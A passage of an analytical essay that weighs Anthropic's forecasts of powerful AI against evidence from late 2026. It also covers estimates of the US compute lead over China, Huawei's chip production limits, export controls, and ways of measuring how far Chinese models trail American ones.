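The date Anthropic seems to have in mind has moved, though. At the end of January 2025, the midpoint of Amodei's window was the start of 2027, about 23 months away. In June 2026 he gave it another year or two, which puts the midpoint around December 2027, about 18 months away. Over those 17 months, the expected date slipped by about 11 months. It came about five months closer, whereas a fixed date would have come 17 months closer and one that was "always two years away" would have come no closer. These figures are rough because "a year or two" is vague, but the pattern fits Ding's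 joke, which he borrows from basketball, better than it fits a fixed date.

In January 2026 Amodei introduced his estimate of one to two years with the words "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace", but that essay gave 2026 as the earliest date. By repeating the interval instead of the year, he moved the earliest date to 2027 while presenting it as the same claim.

Anthropic's web post, by contrast, overstates the same essay's forecast. It cites the essay for the statement that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but the essay called 2026 possible and allowed for a much longer wait. The submission that the post was summarizing also used "could". The post's wording will look the worst of these if powerful AI has not appeared by the spring of 2027.

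Anthropic's dates have moved earlier as well as later. PYMNTS reported that soon after the 2024 essay, Amodei called 2026 the earliest date but not necessarily the most likely one, and said he would bet on "this decade". Within three months he and Pottinger had settled on 2027, so his forecast became bolder before it moved later. A 2028 arrival would still be well within his original bet. In March 2025 Anthropic also anticipated dramatic advances over the next two to four years, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity, and Mythos Preview came 13 months later. Clark's latest revision moved his date earlier.

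Ding's complaint is also partly about other people, since he says he has heard in AI governance circles since 2017 that AGI was two years away. Anthropic's statements in the table go back only to 2024, and as of early December 2026 none of their deadlines had passed, although the strictest reading of "by 2027" puts that deadline less than a month away. His criticism of Amodei's timing of powerful AI is fair, but it doesn't show that the 2028 forecast is wrong, because forecasters who keep moving a date by a year may still be only a year or two off.

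The delay weakens the claim that 2026 is the decisive year for policy. Ding points out that chip controls may push China to build its own industry, a drawback that matters more if AI takes a decade to become important. A one-year delay would affect that trade-off much less.

### Why Anthropic expects it so soon

Anthropic bases the forecast on scaling laws, on AI's growing part in building AI, and on what Mythos Preview can do. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei illustrated scaling laws with made-up numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. He guessed that better methods also make each dollar about four times as effective every year. Over two years that is a 16-fold gain, equivalent to about 1.2 tenfold increases in spending, so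 in his example a $10 million model would go from 40% to 64% on the same budget. Companies are also increasing their budgets, so he expects fast progress.

A curve like this relates computing power to test scores, but it doesn't show what score would match a Nobel Prize winner's ability. For that, Amodei relies on his judgment of the trend. He observed in January 2026 that AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met now gave it almost all their coding. He thought that if the trend continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though he conceded that it was "not certain" to continue.

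The best numerical support comes from METR, a research group that estimates how long a task AI can complete. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Clark lists the results:

| Year | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | 40 minutes |
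| 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | About 12 hours |

Going from 30 seconds to 12 hours takes between ten and eleven doublings, or one every four to five months. At that pace, models would reach tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, around the middle of 2027. This is a reasonable argument for a 2028 deadline. But succeeding half the time falls well short of Amodei's definition, and software tasks that a computer can score are easier to hand over to models than most professional work.

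Anthropic's second reason has grown in importance. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but he thought the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence would limit smarter systems. By January 2026, he was describing a feedback loop "gathering steam month by month" and said a model might be able to build the next one by itself in one to two years. Axios reported at the time that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. The May edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, a week before the 2028 paper, Anthropic announced "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research.

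In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since some of it may be needlessly long or serve experiments of little value. Anthropic also wrote there that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, and its timeline gave "20XX?" as the date for closing the loop. However, the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23* reports that Anthropic says it is on track to fully automate AI research as soon as early 2027.

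Clark's benchmarks show why people inside the company can hold both views. In one Anthropic test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. In another test, PostTrainBench, models further train a small open-weight model to do better on exams. The best systems scored 25–28%, against 51% for the versions that human researchers at AI companies had made.

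Clark thinks most AI research is engineering, in which developers make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Models might therefore automate much of it without having original ideas. But he thinks research also needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way, so he gave 2027 only a 30% chance. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that humans must fix.

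#### Mythos Preview and the Firefox bugs

Anthropic treats Mythos Preview as a sign that the acceleration has begun. Firefox's developers got access to it through Project Glasswing, and in April 2026 they fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

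The figure counts repairs, so it reflects the developers' effort as well as the model's skill at finding faults. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bugs were serious. Ding adds in a footnote that the work with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, showed that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well protected. In June Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models matter to national strategy. That is a reasonable conclusion about hacking, which doesn't require Nobel-level ability in biology or engineering. The case supports the forecast mainly by showing that a skill can improve suddenly, so slow progress in another field in 2026 doesn't rule out a jump in 2027.

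### What happened by late 2026

In the following months, the strongest evidence came from mathematics. Early in 2026, Clark reported, mathematicians had set a Google model to work on about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The success rate rose from about 2% to 9%, although the two sets of problems differ.

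*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months during the wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computing. Its AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

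The results in mathematics bear on Clark's doubt about creativity and were one of his two reasons for bringing his estimate forward to 2027. The other was TasteVal, a test of how well models design and interpret experiments, described in Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026). Researchers gave 20 models eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data. Each model proposed experiments, a standard coding agent ran them, and the model analyzed the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of human specialists with less than half the computing power. Among leading models, this kind of efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

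TasteVal is weaker evidence than that pace suggests. The quality of the final results doubled only about every 15 months, without the same acceleration. A system that builds its own successor also has to decide which problem is worth studying, train a new AI and choose how to change itself. Exame points out that the models in TasteVal didn't have to do any of this.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and the researchers presumably kept those they expected the agents to fail.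 Early in the year, METR had already found 50% success on 12-hour tasks in its tests. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that test results overstate how much of a researcher's day AI can take over.

Google DeepMind's experience is stronger evidence against Anthropic's second reason. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company said in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

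AI can write most of the code for a research project without speeding up the research much. If coding is half of the project and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of the original time, which is about 1.8 times faster. If people must check and correct the code, the gain is smaller. The limit disappears only when AI can do the other half too, so it matters whether models can choose problems and judge results.

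DeepMind's account changed within weeks. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been describing newer models, or using the phrase for any help that AI gives its developers. The October report is stronger evidence because it included measurements. Together with OpenAI's figures, it suggests that AI was doing a rapidly growing share of research work by late 2026 but had not yet clearly sped up the whole process.

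#### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October. The public did badly, and so did superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on general questions. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that by July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

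Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Amodei is one of them, and his record in the table above fits that description. It would be reasonable to add some time to his dates, but the scores don't support dismissing them, since the skeptics' errors were larger. Todd's scoring covers a short period in which AI improved quickly, which favors anyone who expected fast progress. It also covers things like revenue and test scores, which are easier to define than a country of geniuses.

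### Which parts of the definition AI has met

Unless a forecast defines its terms, people can declare it fulfilled whenever they like. In October, Clark told an audience at the IMF and World Bank meetings that "the singularity is here", as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports. He meant that AI had begun to speed up scientific discovery, which is a much easier standard to meet than Amodei's six properties for powerful AI. By early December 2026, AI had some of those properties but not all six.

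| Property | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Partly met. AI proves important theorems and writes complex software. Evidence of similar ability in biology, engineering and literature is much thinner. |
| Uses a remote worker's tools better than the best humans | Partly met. Agents can operate the tools, but OpenAI's failed at most of the tasks in one common kind of coding. |
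| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met. Some runs last days, but OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks of two to four hours. |
| Controls physical equipment | Met in a basic sense. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. |
| Millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed | Speed met: Amodei put models in this range in 2024. He expected hardware for millions of copies around 2027. |
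| Copies cooperate as people do | Partly met. Clark describes agents that manage other agents, and a team of them that beat a human baseline on a small safety research problem. |

AI still falls short mainly in breadth and reliability. It has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in proofs, code and the TasteVal problems, because developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Clark acknowledged in May that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI. A biologist may wait months to learn whether an idea was good, and no automatic test can tell a great novel from a competent one. If skill in checkable fields carries over to the others, powerful AI in Amodei's sense is realistic by the end of 2028. If each field needs its own evidence that is slow to gather, it will take longer, even while AI keeps transforming mathematics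 and software. Early 2027, the date in Anthropic's web post, looks too soon in either case.

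## Counting chips to estimate the US compute advantage

Anthropic's two estimates of the US lead in compute measure different things. The first compares two companies' yearly output: Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, so Nvidia leads by 25 to 1 and then 50 to 1. The second compares the two countries' compute, and puts the US at only about 11 times China's level, even with tighter controls. The second lead can be smaller because China also uses imported chips, chips from other Chinese makers and chips from earlier years.

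### Adding up chips of different power

Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful than Huawei's that counting them one for one would be misleading. US export rules score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it performs only 989 trillion, but 989 × 16 gives almost the same score, so a chip doesn't score twice as high just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

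To estimate a company's output, analysts multiply each type of chip's score by the number produced and add up the results. They often express the total in H100-equivalents. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, scores 8,000 and counts as about half an H100. The older Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs during the year. That comes to 1,070,000 × 0.5 + 430,000 × 0.8, or roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's average chip now counts as almost four H100s, so its 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's.

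Nvidia's B300 scores 54,000 with 4-bit numbers but only 36,000 with 8-bit ones, because it performs three times as many operations at 4 bits. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) thought most AI training did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic, so crediting Nvidia with its full 4-bit speed exaggerates its advantage, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

### Where the 4% and 2% come from

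McGuire calculated both percentages in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He took each chip's computing power from the two companies' published roadmaps and multiplied it by assumed production. For Nvidia's production, he started from its chief executive's figure for 2025 and added 50% a year. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranged from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to 400,000, according to people familiar with the company's plans. McGuire used the top of that range for his median case and doubled it for a high case.

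| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls in the high case even though its production at least doubles each year, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire expected the best Nvidia chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by late 2027, up from five times in 2025.

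Anthropic's figures of 4% and 2% for Huawei's share are from the high case, although the 2028 paper doesn't mention this. The median case is more favorable to Anthropic's argument, with Huawei's share under 3% and falling to 1% by 2027.

McGuire's high-case numbers also turned out to be more accurate, though he called them "very aggressive". Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. That is four times the Commerce Department's estimate. Some of those chips were probably 910Bs, which are weaker than the 910Cs McGuire assumed, so Huawei's total computing power was somewhat below his high case. For 2026, Epoch AI's chip counts are lower than McGuire's for both companies, so the percentage barely changes. Even with the assumptions in its range that most favor Huawei, Epoch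 AI puts Huawei's share at only 6%.

Anthropic had been less careful in its Senate testimony. Chhabra told senators in December 2025 that American designers' chips outnumbered China's "likely by two orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold. But Nvidia's 4.5 million chips that year were less than six times Huawei's 812,000, and including other makers on both sides doesn't bring the ratio close to 100.

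Some estimates of Huawei's share are lower than 4%. Feith (2026), testifying to a Senate committee in June, cited an IFP estimate of 1–2% of American output. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the share below 1%, but it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its American competitors. One of those competitors, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei was expected to make all year. Huawei's Chinese rivals add less computing power. They shipped about half of all Chinese AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of the computing power China produces.

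### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest ones, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, SMIC would have bought at least one EUV machine in 2019 if governments had allowed it. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and builds up each fine pattern in several exposures, which is slower, costlier and riskier. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's own advanced machines to change this before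 2030.

The amount SMIC can produce also depends on its yield, the share of its chips that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to have one. With D defects per square millimeter, a piece of area A has no defects with probability e^(−DA). In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimeters work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of pieces measuring 800 square millimeters would. The 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimeters, and 18% of pieces that size would work. The 950 has two of about 400, and 35% of those would work. The real percentages are uncertain, but the pattern explains why the 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026, is less powerful than its predecessor. McGuire thought the decline might be a sign of production trouble. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller pieces because SMIC can make more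 good ones.

Memory is an even tighter limit. An AI processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so chipmakers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips with thousands of connections. Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has only begun to make HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory, and the other 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or got from smugglers.

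The stockpile makes Huawei's output hard to forecast. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect. SemiAnalysis, a research firm McGuire cites, had expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025, far fewer than it shipped. TSMC also made about 3 million processors for Huawei through a front company, enough for roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Much of Huawei's production has therefore consisted of assembling foreign parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

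### How the chips perform in practice

Advertised scores overstate how well Huawei's chips perform, especially in training. DeepSeek found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its score is 80% as high. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) compares the newer Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300. The GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth and can serve users about three times as fast. In training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and one failure can delay them all, the GB300 performs eight to ten times as well.

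The 4% figure therefore overstates Huawei's share of training capacity. Its chips are more useful for running finished models, which matters for Anthropic's warning that China might put slightly weaker models to better use.

### The 11-times estimate and other ratios

Anthropic attributes the 11-to-1 ratio to "one study" without giving the study's method or date. Other published ratios range from 1.2-to-1 to 49-to-1, mostly because they count different things or assume different export rules. IFP's ratios, between 21-to-1 and 49-to-1, cover only chips made in 2026 and assume that China neither imports nor smuggles any. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips have gone since 2022, and estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% and other countries a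 combined 10%, which leaves about 75% for the United States.

| Source | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | Compute made in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 to 1 |
| IFP, as ChinaTalk reports | The top labs in each country | 16 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Each country's compute, if Washington tightens its restrictions | 11 to 1 |
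| Parrack | The two countries' compute in October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | Each country's share of the world's compute | 5 to 1 |
| IFP | Compute made in 2026, with unlimited H200 exports | 1.2–6.7 to 1 |

Ratios for new domestic production are the highest because they leave out the Nvidia chips China has bought. Anthropic's figure is well below them, so the study probably counts older or imported chips, or assumes that some still get past export controls. The figure is only modestly above the estimates for 2026, so tighter controls would improve the American position somewhat, but not by an order of magnitude.

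Any such ratio depends on quantities that nobody can observe directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A ratio of 11 to 1 based on the central estimate would become about 13.5 to 1 at the low end of that range and 7.5 to 1 at the high end. The choice between 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic matters even more, since it accounts for the whole gap between IFP's ratios of 21 and 49 to 1. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that without a credible number, judgments of how well export controls work rest on "hunches".

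### What the licensed H200s would add

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, so the maximum of about 750,000 chips would equal the same number of H100s by TPP, or 85% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If all of Huawei's chips fall as far short of their TPP scores as the 910C does, its output would equal only about 660,000 H100s in practice, less than the licensed maximum.

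The same chips amount to about 3% of Nvidia's output, so a concession that is small by American standards could nearly double the supply of new chips that China gets from Huawei. Counting only Nvidia and Huawei chips, Nvidia's output for the rest of the world would fall from 26 times China's supply to about 14 times. One firm's full allowance would provide almost as much computing power as Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which holds 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

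McGuire had warned that H200 exports could give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. But he assumed exports of 3 million chips, four times the licensed maximum. IFP also warned that the H200 uses memory that could go into better chips for American customers. If memory is the limiting factor, every 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and the United States would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. By May none of the licensed chips had reached China, because Beijing had told its companies to hold off.

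### Whether more compute leads to better algorithms

Anthropic expects the American advantage in chips to help US labs develop better algorithms too, which would compound their lead. Even without this compounding, a Chinese lab with one eleventh of the compute would need algorithms roughly 11 times as efficient to catch up. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, an 11-fold gain would take about 21 months.

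This is a good answer to the simplest form of the objection that scarcity makes Chinese labs inventive. They are inventive, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes their efforts to get more out of limited compute and make models cheaper to run. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations. Using every parameter for each token would have taken 33 times as many. But American labs can use the same kind of design on many more chips, so the design doesn't close the gap unless they fail to notice it.

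Ideas also spread from American labs to Chinese ones, which weakens Anthropic's claim that the advantage compounds. If Chinese labs soon learn what American ones have discovered, the Americans keep their advantage in chips but don't accumulate a separate one in algorithms. Compounding also depends on how much extra experiments help. A lab with 11 times the compute might make discoveries 11 times as fast, or only 3.3 times as fast if the pace rises with the square root of compute. Anthropic doesn't estimate this relationship. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham offer some support for the view that research needs a lot of chips. They think the final training run may use only a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model.

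Chinese executives say they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. DeepSeek repeated in a December 2025 technical paper that compute was its biggest constraint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations of catching up.

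These statements are more credible because they conflict with Beijing's line that the controls are futile. But executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, and IFP notes that the big American cloud providers also cite a lack of compute as a significant limit on their business. The testimony is good evidence that more chips would help Chinese labs, but it doesn't show how far the labs would fall behind with fewer.

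### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2025, it had 55% of shipments and Chinese makers had 41%, or 1.65 million units, according to IDC. Critics attribute this shift to the controls. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that they prompted China to invest heavily in its own industry, and that China's willingness to stop buying from Nvidia showed confidence in the results. Brookings' *Ball game's over* warns that extending chip controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies.

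The 41% is a share of the number of chips sold, and those chips vary widely in processing power. The H20, the best chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China in 2025, has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power and about a fifth of the 910C's. If most of the Nvidia shipments were H20s, Chinese makers supplied well over 41% of the processing power. But many of their chips contained foreign parts. A teardown of a 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the 41% is a better measure of Chinese makers' sales than of their ability to make chips themselves.

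Anthropic replies that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips before the controls, citing the Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. This shows that Beijing's ambition predates the controls, but the controls could still have strengthened it by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT.

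DeepSeek is another such customer, and it shows how more use can improve Huawei's software. It once tried to train a model on Ascend chips but had to return to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. In April 2026 it released a preview of V4, which it had optimized for Ascend. In remarks that leaked in July, Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that the Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training. They found no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei hardware for V4's initial training, which needs the most compute. Meituan's LongCat is better evidence of self-sufficiency. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham judge this technically plausible.

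The objection is much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. Banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while banning EUV machines limits how many it can serve. AI Frontiers estimates that without controls SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. If so, the controls as a whole have probably slowed China's chip industry even while increasing demand for its products. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's effort.

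Selling China more chips might not weaken that effort either. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing also blocked purchases of the H200 after Washington approved it. According to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing did so to protect its own industry. China seems willing to give up computing power in the short run to become independent, with or without American controls.

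### The gap in late 2026

The gap in yearly production is widening. Huawei is on course to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025, but its newest chip is less powerful than the one before. That is a 1.9-fold increase in chip count, while the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. It projects that by 2028 Nvidia will produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year and Huawei about 1 million, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's, down from nearly 4% in 2026.

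China's ability to make chips without foreign memory is improving quickly, however. If only Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM are counted, Nvidia's advantage falls from nearly 200 to 1 in 2026 to about 100 to 1 in 2028, because Huawei's output of those chips rises about eightfold while Nvidia's total output rises about fourfold. Huawei's total output barely grows because the Chinese memory replaces its stockpile of foreign memory. Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI's rough estimate of Huawei's output in 2030 is only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

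It is less clear that the gap in total compute is widening. The AI Futures Project expects China's share of the world's compute to stay at about 15% through 2027, even after allowing for smuggling and more domestic production. Epoch AI's estimate of 10% since 2022 is lower, but the methods differ, so the two figures don't show a decline. Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, so a Beijing lab that trains its model in a Malaysian data center may have plenty of compute that these estimates miss.

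## Measuring how far Chinese models are behind

America's advantage in chips helps Anthropic's argument only if it leads to better models. Anthropic put the US lead in models at "at least several months" in May 2026 and gave 12–24 months only as a possibility for 2028, but some coverage confused the two. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026) presented 12–24 months as the gap that experts see today, and the first scenario as one in which the US keeps it. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic writes of a chance to "lock in" such a lead, which sounds like keeping one the US already has. But it reverses the policy argument, because if the US were already that far ahead, the existing controls would have achieved Anthropic's goal.

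The current lead is hard to measure. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind", and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in May that China was "substantially behind". Both could be right, because different ways of measuring the gap give very different results, sometimes for the same model. Researchers can compare scores on the same test, work out how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current score, or test models on unpublished tasks.

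### What a 2.7% lead on Arena means

Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings, much like chess ratings. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Fudan University cites, the top US model was 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one on Arena in March 2026.

Top ratings at the time were around 1,500. If the US model was rated 1,500, a 2.7% lead puts the Chinese model at about 1,461, or 39 points lower. On a chess-style scale, a model that is d points ahead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. For 39 points, that is 56%. The percentage lead means little by itself because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

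A small gap on Arena is compatible with a large gap on hard problems, because many of the questions people ask are easy. Suppose both models do equally well on 80% of questions. The US model would then have to win about 80% of the rest to win 56% of comparisons overall.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. The result came from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and it covers only one skill, which voters can judge at a glance.

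Score differences also depend on which tests go into the score. On 1 September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Moonshot's newest model 11 to 12 points behind. But Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), so these figures don't show that the gap quadrupled.

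### Measuring the gap as a delay

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) avoided that problem by using a different index from the same firm. This index scores old and new models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 93 days before Raschka made the comparison on 3 December. The estimate that China is about three months behind comes from this comparison.

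The 93-day figure is the age of the best Chinese score, so it grows every day until a Chinese lab releases something better. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the delay was 64 days. According to EconoTimes, Moonshot had already offered the model through its app and API on 23 October, so a Chinese lab had matched Fable 5.1 after 52 days.

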